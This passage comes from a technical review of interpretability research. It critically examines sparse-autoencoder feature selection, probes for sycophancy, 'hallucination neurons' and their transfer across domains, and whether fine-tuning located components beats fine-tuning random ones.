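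Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in between, both scores were low. A few features scored high on both, but even these can behave unexpectedly. For example, one feature with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses".

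Choosing features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 opening phrases and counted the listed tokens in each continuation of up to twenty tokens. They checked fluency with perplexity, which is high when another model assigns the text a low probability. Continuations contained 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens on average without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 with only features whose output score was at least 0.9. Random selections of the same size brought no improvement. But this test favours the output score, because both are based on the same tokens.

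The AxBench ratings are more independent. These are the overall scores, from 0 to 2, for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Difference in means steers the model along the average activation when a concept is present minus the average when it is absent. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 train small edits to the activations.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
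| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the scores that Wu and colleagues published. Compared with their own run without selection, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. In layer 31, their score without selection differs from the published one by 0.247, three times the gain from selection. They suggest that the instructions they sampled or an unstable judge may explain this difference. Every concept in the benchmark comes with its own feature, so excluding a feature apparently excludes its concept. If so, the selected features cover only some of the 500 concepts for each layer,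 while the other methods cover all of them.

Jørgensen and Hansen found the output score less useful. Removing it from their procedure made steering only slightly worse, which surprised them because a feature that correlates with a topic need not cause anything. Perhaps matching features to whole posts already favours features that carry a topic through a text over ones that respond to single words.

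*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) deals with the rule closest to the one O'Brien and colleagues used. It reports that, across several methods and tasks, the features with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour are not the best for steering. Features whose directions resemble a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well. One likely reason is that SAEs often split a concept into several similar features, and a ranking may pick one and miss the rest.

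A researcher can't apply the output score to sycophancy directly, because the words that express agreement depend on the question. They can instead amplify and remove each candidate feature, running the sycophancy tests each time. Most of the steering evidence also comes from SAEs trained on the residual stream, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used SAEs for MLP blocks.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

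In AxBench, Wu and colleagues gave the simpler methods up to 144 synthetic examples for each concept, while the SAE relied on a feature somebody had already labelled. A wrong label therefore hurt only the SAE. This makes AxBench a somewhat harsh test of SAE features, but less so for targeted fine-tuning, because O'Brien and colleagues had labelled examples of sycophancy and could have used any of the supervised methods too.

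Jørgensen and Hansen's claim that features can steer almost as well as LoRA has a similar problem. They took LoRA's score from AxBench but tested their features on different, apparently simpler topics. Prompting scored higher on these topics than on AxBench's, so LoRA might have too.

SAEs don't help much with detection either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained some probes on the raw activations and others on up to 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then selected the method that did best on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options. Including SAE probes changed the selected method in 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered the average result on new data. SAE probes didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, one class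 was much larger than the other, or some labels were wrong.

They also did worse on many of the eight tasks with altered inputs. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". In English, a single SAE feature did this with an AUC of 0.99, where AUC is the probability that the feature ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. If a feature for sycophancy depends on English wording in the same way, neurons chosen from it may have nothing to do with sycophancy in French.

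A weak baseline can make SAE probes look better by comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token of each text, SAE probes did best on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. The figure rose to 19.6 per cent when they gave the SAE probes the maximum of each feature over all tokens, then fell to 8.7 per cent when they added a probe on raw activations that learned which tokens to use. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate over all tokens worked poorly. If O'Brien and colleagues did this for their raw probe, as they did for their SAE features, that would help explain the probe's low accuracy in one of their two sets of results.

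In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Partly for this reason, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni and his co-authors are a little more hopeful in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, saying that future SAEs may be useful even if current ones are not.

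SAE probes have improved only slightly so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published over about fifteen months and found no statistically significant trend in probe performance. Narayanaswamy and colleagues instead changed the training data, replacing 30 per cent of the tokens with "..." so that the SAE would rely less on words that usually occur together. This improved SAE probes on unfamiliar inputs by 2.4 per cent in Gemma 2 2B, but probes on raw activations still did better.

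### SAEs with random directions

An SAE has so many features that a search with labelled examples might find useful ones even if their directions were random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training SAEs with restrictions on the encoder or decoder. One version kept the decoder vectors at their random starting directions, and another did the same for the encoder. In a third, the decoder vectors could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

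In an SAE with random decoder vectors, the best single feature could predict a concept as accurately as the best one in an ordinary SAE. Both had an accuracy of 0.70 at one sparsity setting in Gemma 2 2B. A feature's success at predicting sycophancy is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that feature's direction.

The results for causal editing are more favourable to SAEs. In this test, Korznikov and colleagues replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing one fact and at preserving the others. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher numbers of active features, while those with random decoder vectors scored 0.57 to 0.62. The third version reached 0.78, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that editing scores can't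 be used to distinguish learned features from random ones.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the third version isn't very random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the start, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The third version could therefore still learn a lot, and the fully random decoders did clearly worse. Learned directions do seem to help with editing, though searching among random ones works surprisingly well.

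Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, although the SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the directions the SAEs found were the most frequent ones. If real models resemble this data, an SAE trained on general text may have no feature for a rare behaviour, and a probe would have to build one from features for more common things.

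### Absorption, random seeds and automatic labels

Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate because a more specific feature already represents the general concept. Suppose a model represents "animal" by the vector (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a dog, so that a text about a dog has the vector (1, 1). An SAE could represent this vector with two features of strength 1, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It could also learn a single dog feature that points along (1, 1), which needs a strength of only 1.41 to reconstruct the same vector and so gives a penalty of 1.41λ. The second solution has a lower loss, and in it the animal feature is inactive whenever the animal is a dog.

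Removing the animal feature would then have no effect on texts about dogs. Similarly, a feature for deferring to users might be inactive when the user cites an expert, because a separate feature for cited experts has absorbed it. A researcher who tested only the general feature would conclude that it plays no part in such cases, although its direction is still present inside the other feature. The masked training by Narayanaswamy and colleagues reduces absorption in some settings. In Gemma 2 2B, it raised the score for freedom from absorption from 90.8 to 94.6 with 20 active features per token, but lowered it from 99.0 to 97.3 with 80.

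An SAE's random initial weights also affect which features it learns. Suppose the vector for a wine is the sum of one direction for its colour and another for its country, and that red French, white French, red Italian and white Italian wines are equally common. An SAE with room for only two wine features, one active at a time, could learn "red" and "white", or "French" and "Italian". If all four directions are perpendicular and equally long, both solutions have the same reconstruction error and sparsity, so the initial weights determine which one the SAE learns.

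Paulo and Belrose, cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Using a different SAE might therefore lead to the selection of quite different neurons. O'Brien and colleagues used a single public collection of SAEs, so we don't know how stable their selection is. To find out, one could train several SAEs with different seeds, repeat the selection with each, and count the neurons that are selected every time.

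Automatic feature labels can also be wrong. A language model usually writes them after reading a few texts on which the feature is most active, and it can pick out the wrong thing they have in common. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed this feature, and someone who used it to edit the names of scientists might have changed what the model writes about Italy instead.

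A label can also be accurate without the feature being important. Korznikov and colleagues had another model use the labels to predict which texts would activate each feature. Its predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for an ordinary SAE and 88 per cent for one whose decoder vectors had to stay near their random starting directions. Neither figure measures how raising a feature would change the model's behaviour.

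### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Even with perfect features, a probe's weights would be a poor guide to causes. Suppose one coordinate of the activation vector is s + n, where s says whether the answer is sycophantic and n is something irrelevant, such as prompt length. A second coordinate is just n. A probe can recover s exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, with weights of 1 and −1. If a researcher ranks the coordinates by the size of their weights, the two tie for first place, although the second contains no information about sycophancy.

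Jørgensen and Hansen cite a brain-imaging paper by Haufe and colleagues (2014), which points out that a linear model can give an input a large weight merely because it helps to cancel noise in another input. For this reason, they take a feature's direction from the decoder, which describes what the feature adds, rather than the encoder, which only has to detect it. O'Brien and colleagues also use the decoder, but they multiply it by the weights of a probe, which brings the problem back. A feature that merely helps to cancel noise can get a large probe weight, and its decoder vector then affects which neurons they select.

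A coordinate can also contain the right information without the model using it. Suppose one coordinate is 3s and another is s, where s is the sycophancy signal, and the later layers read only the second. Either coordinate is enough to predict sycophancy, but a probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights will give the first more weight, because a larger coordinate needs a smaller weight to produce the same prediction. With a very weak penalty, the weights are about 0.3 and 0.1. Yet setting the first coordinate to zero would not change the model's answer, while setting the second to zero would remove the signal entirely. The probe therefore ranks the coordinates in the opposite order to their effect on the model, even though its predictions are perfect on any new data with the same structure.

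### From a direction to a few neurons

Even if interventions show that a direction causes sycophancy, this is not yet evidence that a few neurons chosen from it do. The steering experiments with SAE features add the whole decoder vector and don't test its largest entries separately.

If the entries of a direction follow a normal distribution, the largest 3 per cent contain about a fifth of its squared length. Adding only those entries to the model's activations gives about a fifth of the original push along the direction. Multiplying them by five restores the full push, but also adds a push twice as large in other directions. Those directions overlap with features that may be unrelated to sycophancy.

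Real decoder vectors may be more concentrated than this, as the entries that O'Brien and colleagues decoded seem to have been. A researcher could test this without any training by steering with the whole direction, then with only the selected coordinates, and then with an equal number of coordinates chosen at random. Comparing the effects on sycophancy and fluency would show how much of the causal evidence for the direction carries over to the selected coordinates.

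The problem also applies to hidden neurons, because thousands of small contributions to a direction can matter as much as a few large ones. Arad and colleagues cite the spread of single concepts over many neurons as one reason to use SAEs. If a concept were concentrated in a few neurons, one could often study them directly. Using an SAE to find a direction and then keeping only a few neurons assumes that the behaviour is spread out enough to need an SAE, but concentrated enough for those few neurons to capture it.

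## Hallucination neurons and their transfer between domains

A researcher can also skip the SAE and train a probe directly on a model's hidden neurons. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *H-Neurons* for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. They report that fewer than one in a thousand neurons are enough to predict when a model hallucinates, and that scaling these neurons up makes the model more compliant. Five later projects have repeated or extended parts of this work, so there is more evidence on it than on most claims that a probe has found a few neurons responsible for a behaviour.

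### Measuring a neuron's contribution

Gao and colleagues began with TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only questions that the model got right all ten times, or got wrong all ten times without ever declining to answer. This left 1,000 questions of each kind. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contain the answer, such as a name, and separate them from filler like "The answer is".

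For each token they computed a score called CETT for every hidden neuron:

CETT_j = |a_j| × ‖d_j‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖

Here a_j is the neuron's activation, d_j is its output vector and MLP(x) is the whole output of the MLP block. If the activation is 2, the output vector has length 0.5 and the block's output has length 20, the score is 0.05. An activation of −2, which subtracts the output vector, gets the same score. The score measures the size of the neuron's contribution but not its direction or its effect on the answer, so Gao and colleagues go too far in calling it a measure of causal efficacy.

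Each response yields two lists of scores, one averaged over the answer tokens and one over all other tokens. A linear classifier has to distinguish the 1,000 lists from wrong answers from the other 3,000. Its training minimises

−log-likelihood + λ‖θ‖₁

where θ holds one weight per neuron. The second term, an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the weights and makes most of them exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons.

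Gao and colleagues tried several values of λ and chose the one with the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score when the selected neurons were suppressed. This favours sets of neurons whose suppression doesn't harm the model's answers to trivia questions, so good performance on TriviaQA is weak evidence about side effects.

The sets of hallucination neurons are tiny. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reported share is 0.02 per thousand, or about nine of the model's 458,752 hidden neurons. Mistral 7B has the largest share, at 0.35 per thousand, or about 160 neurons.

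### Detecting wrong answers

Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new TriviaQA questions, web search questions (NQ), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes an invented medicine. The test sets have equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful responses, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy of a classifier trained on the same number of random neurons in brackets.

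| Model | TriviaQA | NQ | BioASQ | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
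| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-neurons beat random neurons everywhere except on invented questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where they did worse than guessing. This is solid evidence that the neurons predict the behaviour, which is the weakest kind of claim. But questions that a model always gets wrong tend to be about obscure things, so the neurons might respond to unfamiliar names, whether or not the model makes something up.

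The invented questions are a partial check, because all the names in them are unfamiliar and so the classifier can't reach high accuracy by detecting obscurity alone. But a faithful response to such a question is presumably a refusal, so the classifier may only be distinguishing answers from refusals. That seems to be easy in Mistral 7B, where even a classifier using random neurons was 81 per cent accurate.

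### Scaling and over-compliance

To test for causal effects, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model generated text. They hypothesised that hallucination is one form of over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. They mainly measured four other forms of over-compliance rather than factual errors: accepting a false premise in a question (FalseQA), adopting false information from a supplied text (FaithEval), abandoning a correct answer after "Are you sure?", and obeying harmful instructions.

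Compliance generally rose with α on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit of α in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. The curves weren't always smooth, and in Gemma 3 4B sycophancy rose and then fell as α increased. Surprisingly, neurons found with plain trivia questions affect sycophancy, but Gao and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons in this experiment.

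*Current results*, an independent replication on Gemma 3 4B published online without peer review, adds a control with random sets of neurons. Its 38 H-neurons detected hallucinations with 76.5 per cent accuracy. Raising α from 1 to 3 increased the share of FaithEval questions on which the model adopted false information from the supplied text by 4.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 6.1). The slope was 2.09 points per unit of α for the H-neurons and averaged 0.02 for random sets of 38. Changing α affected whether the model adopted the false information on only 138 of the 1,000 questions.

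The replication also shows how easily the scoring can mislead. As α rose under a different FaithEval prompt, the model began to write out its answers instead of giving a letter. The scoring program could not parse these answers, so compliance appeared to fall. For harmful instructions, whether compliance clearly increased depended on which automatic evaluator judged the responses.

### From trivia to law, finance and code

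*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) trained a separate L1 classifier for each of six domains and tested each classifier on all six, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the models. The last column gives each classifier's mean AUC on the five domains it wasn't trained on.

| Domain | Task | Answer format | Same domain | Other domains |
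|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Trivia questions | Free text | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law | Identifying the holding of a case | Multiple choice | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Finance | Sentiment of a sentence | Three labels | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | School science | Multiple choice | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Morality | Judging an action | Two labels | 0.846 | 0.575 |
| Code | Finding vulnerabilities | Two labels | 0.585 | 0.507 |

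Overall, the AUC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains, where 0.5 is chance. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains have different hallucination neurons. But the answer format also changes between domains, and "hallucination" here means any wrong answer, including a misjudged sentiment. Transfer was best between law and science, with an AUC of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both domains need structured reasoning, but law and science are also the only two domains tested with multiple-choice questions.

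Format might also explain why some classifiers did far worse than chance. In one model, the classifier trained on code had an AUC of 0.210 on moral questions. If the model's mistakes on code were mostly "yes" answers and its mistakes on moral questions were mostly "no" answers, a classifier that only detects "yes" would appear to work on code but score below chance on moral questions. This could happen without any neuron having opposite roles in the two kinds of hallucination.

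A shared format doesn't guarantee transfer, however. Morality and code both use two labels, but the average AUC between them was only 0.508 in one direction and 0.530 in the other. Detection hardly worked even within code, though. The classifiers that Gao and colleagues trained on trivia did work on biomedical questions, which also have short free-form answers. But transfer was poor even within a single kind of text in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, for which Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-32B to detect errors in the references it writes. They trained one probe for each of five fields, such as title, authors or year. The probes had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on their own fields, but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others. A detector may therefore fail when only the type of fact changes.

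Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the H-neurons in three of the models, using 200 held-out questions per domain. Setting them to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by +0.0019 within the domain (about seven of 3,600 answers, p = 0.316) and by +0.0001 in other domains. Tripling their activations had no clear effect either, and scaling random neurons had practically none. These are net changes, and the paper doesn't report how many answers changed in each direction.

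### Why an L1 penalty picks one of two neurons

An L1 penalty tends to keep only one of several neurons that carry the same information. Suppose neurons A and B are active on exactly the same examples, but B's scores are always 2 per cent higher. The classifier can make the same predictions with a weight of 3 on A or about 2.94 on B. The penalty is 3λ for A alone, 2.94λ for B alone and 2.97λ for equal weights on both, so the classifier keeps B and gives A a weight of zero. In another sample of questions, A's scores might be slightly higher, and the classifier would keep A instead.

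An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, tends to do the opposite. The penalties for the three options are then 9λ, 8.65λ and 4.41λ, so the classifier keeps both neurons with nearly equal weights.

If A makes the model invent answers and B is only active at the same times, a gradient mask built from the L1 result would train B and freeze A. Training might still succeed, because B could learn to cancel A's contribution. But a slightly different sample would have put a different neuron in the mask.

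Something like this happened in Gemma 3 4B. In the replication with 38 neurons, one neuron had a weight of 12.17, and the next largest weight was 7.39. According to *Anchor 1 appendix*, from the same project, this neuron wasn't selected under stronger penalties and dropped to fifth and then eleventh place under weaker ones. Removing it lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

### Five diagnostics

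Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) devised five tests of such concerns in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, with questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ. Two to nine neurons were enough to detect hallucinations, but detection was much better on BioASQ (an AUC of 0.974 in Gemma) than on NQ (0.628).

The first diagnostic looks for substitutes. For each selected neuron, Cavus and colleagues found the unselected neuron whose scores correlate with it most strongly, and counted how often the correlation exceeded 0.7 in size. The second repeats the selection on five resampled versions of the training data. It measures the agreement between two selections as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The third replaces the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty and checks whether the same neurons still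 have the largest weights. These are the results for Gemma:

| Questions | Neurons selected | With a close substitute | Agreement between resamples | Also selected with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Two sets of ten with an agreement of 0.47 share about six neurons. The selection is far from random, but 19 of the 22 neurons have a close substitute, and most would not be chosen under the other penalty. One would expect this if each neuron represents a larger correlated group.

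Another diagnostic compares the neurons selected for different sets of questions. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ shared one, and BioASQ and NQ shared none. Yet the classifier trained on NQ had an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Information about hallucination evidently exists in many places, and a detector can transfer to a new set of questions even when a search on that set would select entirely different neurons.

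Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, make the same point using random sets of neurons. They predicted wrong answers to medical questions from neurons in a single layer, using four models. Selected neurons did clearly better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the difference had disappeared at about 300. In Llama 3.1 8B, 300 neurons are about 2 per cent of a layer, so a mask of a few per cent could be well past the size at which selecting neurons by their predictive value stops improving prediction.

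In the remaining diagnostic, a causal test, Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing random neurons from the same layers. They conclude that the selected set has an effect beyond the random baseline, even if its individual members aren't special. On TriviaQA, zeroing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while zeroing random neurons lowered it to 48.2. On BioASQ, zeroing the selected neurons lowered MedGemma's accuracy from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent, while zeroing random neurons raised it to 50.4.

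The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the reported significance tests (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026) suggest, because they compare suppression with the unmodified model rather than with suppression of random neurons. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the H-neurons. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the effect attributed to the H-neurons. Suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should also make answers more accurate, but suppressing the H-neurons made them less accurate. Doubling the H-neurons' activations lowered accuracy in both models too, so the effects look more like mild damage to the models than control over hallucination. Cavus and colleagues ran no test of general ability that could rule out such damage.

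### Reconciling the causal results

One causal experiment did find that suppressing neurons made answers more accurate. Chen, Quan and colleagues looked for separate neurons for each field of a bibliographic reference. They selected neurons using combined L1 and L2 penalties, repeated the selection on 20 subsamples and kept only neurons selected in more than 60 per cent of them. Zeroing the 224 title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3 to 82.8 per cent, and zeroing the 78 author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5 to 23.7 per cent.

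However, zeroing the neurons for years and venues made those fields less accurate, by 2.0 and 6.1 points, and the average gain over all five fields was only one point. Each condition covered about 100 references. The located neurons did better than random ones on four of the five fields (p = 0.062), but partly because the random neurons did so much harm. Here are the main causal results together, in percentage points:

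| Source | Outcome | Intervention | Located neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Compliance, four tests | Per unit of α | +2.4 to +3.0 | – |
| *Current results* | Following a false text | Per unit of α | +2.1 | 0.0 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Wrong answers | Zeroing | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Cavus and colleagues | Correct answers, TriviaQA | Zeroing | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Correct titles | Zeroing | +6.5 | −16.4 |

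Both Gao's group and Vaddi and Vaddi used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and scaled activations from zero to three times their normal level, so neither the choice of model nor the strength of the scaling can explain the main disagreement. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that they may have scaled too few neurons to have a causal effect. But Gao's group scaled only about nine neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, while many of the classifiers in the transfer study kept more than 50. The number of neurons could still matter for the positive result on titles, which came from the largest set and a more stable selection.

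The most plausible explanation is the choice of outcome measure. Over-compliance shows up when a model can refuse, object or maintain its position. In five of Vaddi and Vaddi's six domains, the model had to choose from a fixed list, so a less compliant model would still have had to answer, and its lower compliance would not have made the answer more accurate. The accuracy scores of Cavus and colleagues have a related problem, because they count a refusal as wrong. If suppression made the model say "I don't know" more often, including on some questions it could have answered, accuracy would fall even as hallucinations became rarer.

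This explanation is untested, and the neurons also differed. Vaddi and Vaddi left out the division by the block's output when they computed CETT, and they used no separate examples of filler tokens. A direct test would scale one fixed set of neurons on open-ended questions and count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

Even then, the effect might not be useful. Vankadaru and colleagues tried steering with high-scoring neurons and with whole directions in 16 combinations of model and dataset, and neither reliably reduced medical hallucinations. Gao and colleagues write that simply scaling the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

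### From scaling to retraining

These experiments scaled the neurons' activations and did not retrain them. But multiplying a neuron's activation by α has the same effect as multiplying its output vector by α, which masked fine-tuning could do. The compliance results therefore show that an edit confined to a few dozen neurons can change this behaviour in Gemma 3 4B. A null result from scaling is weaker evidence about what training can do, because training can also change the output vector's direction or which inputs activate the neuron.

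The results on compliance also point to likely side effects. Retraining H-neurons to reduce false answers could change how a model responds to doubt, harmful requests and information in the prompt. Some of these changes would be welcome, but a model that relies less on supplied text will also rely less on it when it is correct. The pruned models of Shapira and colleagues similarly became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

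The diagnostics suggest checks that take little compute and can be run before training with a mask built from probe weights, like that of O'Brien and colleagues. One can repeat the selection on resampled data, with another penalty, and with questions in another format, and see how many of the same neurons are selected each time. Fine-tuning with a mask that changes each time may still work well, because its neurons are active at the right moments, but then many other masks should work equally well.

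Gao and colleagues also compared each model's weights before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In most of the models, the H-neurons had changed less than the average neuron. NeFT selects the neurons whose weights change direction most in a trial run, so it would probably have missed many H-neurons. This doesn't show which choice is better, because instruction tuning isn't aimed specifically at hallucination, but the neurons that best predict a behaviour can be largely different from those that training tends to change.

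## Training located components against training random ones

Even neurons that cause a behaviour, rather than just predict it, may not be the best ones to retrain. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) using simple facts, such as that Paris is in France. They measured which layers of a model contribute most to recalling a fact, then tried to change the fact by editing either those layers or others.

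### Where a model recalls a fact and where to change it

They located facts by causal tracing, which compares three runs of a model on the same prompt. In their example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and a normal run gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. The third run has the same noise, but they restore the MLP output for one token, in a few adjacent layers, to its value from the normal run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

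tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

If the third run gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.47, the effect is 0.469/0.922, or 0.51.

To change a fact, they used ROME, an earlier method that adds a rank-one matrix to the down projection of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

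rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

An edit that raises the false answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already produced correctly, and edited each one separately in nine of the model's 28 layers. If a fact were easiest to change in the layer where the model retrieves it, the rewrite score would rise with the tracing effect. In layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

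ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7 per cent probably reflects mostly ROME's failures in that last layer. The other experiments are more informative, because they edited facts by fine-tuning one or five layers, with a limit on how far each weight could move, and tried other goals. One of these was erasing a fact, the goal closest to removing an unwanted behaviour. Over all combinations of method and goal, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

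Their explanation is that many layers could hold a given fact, even though the model uses only some of them. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. The experiments covered only short English statements and fairly small models. They also compared whole layers, so tracing might still help to choose neurons within a layer.

Averaged over many facts, causal tracing sometimes points to the right layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blank tokens and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. They moved a window of four layers through each model and compared the average tracing effect with the average success of edits. The rank correlation was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream, where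 edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effect had faded. A better way of locating the facts would probably not have helped in Dream, because the results of two other methods each had a correlation of 0.98 with those of causal tracing.

In a smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT, the tracing effect was strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent at the last token. Park and Jo chose the layers for their main experiments by trying them out.

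### 800 weight matrices in Mistral-7B

Fine-tuning usually changes many more weights than an edit to a single fact, and has more opportunity to compensate for a poor choice of location. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning located components with fine-tuning random ones. Their located components form a circuit, a part of the network that can reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. They find the circuit by applying activation patching to the connections between components.

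Each component is a whole weight matrix, either one of the four matrices of an attention head or the up or down projection of an MLP block. The experiment therefore can't show whether choosing particular neurons inside a matrix helps. The components also differ greatly in size. An up projection in Mistral-7B has about 59 million weights, more than a hundred times as many as the query matrix of one head.

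Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a target task while also training it on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, to preserve its ability to answer them. One version trained all the weights, another trained only the 800 components that mattered most before training, and a third trained 800 random components with the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices. The 800 are about a fifth of all the components. (They also followed circuits in LLaMA3-8B during ordinary fine-tuning, but ran this comparison only on Mistral.)

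On arithmetic problems such as (2 − 8) − 4, training only the located components and training only random ones both gave higher accuracy than full fine-tuning, with little difference between the two. In repeat tests with nine set sizes, from 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy was between 71 and 76 per cent with located components and between 72 and 75 per cent with random ones. The located set reportedly does better at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but only by a few points at most, and by then training covers nearly 80 per cent of the components, so the selection excludes few of them.

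It is harder to tell what either version preserved, because accuracy on the four-option science questions was between 24 and 27 per cent at every size for both kinds of set, and guessing would give 25 per cent. The arithmetic results are also inconsistent. According to the text, accuracy never rose above its level before training, but according to one table, full fine-tuning raised it by 32.57 points.

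### Forgetting biology and forgetting a pattern

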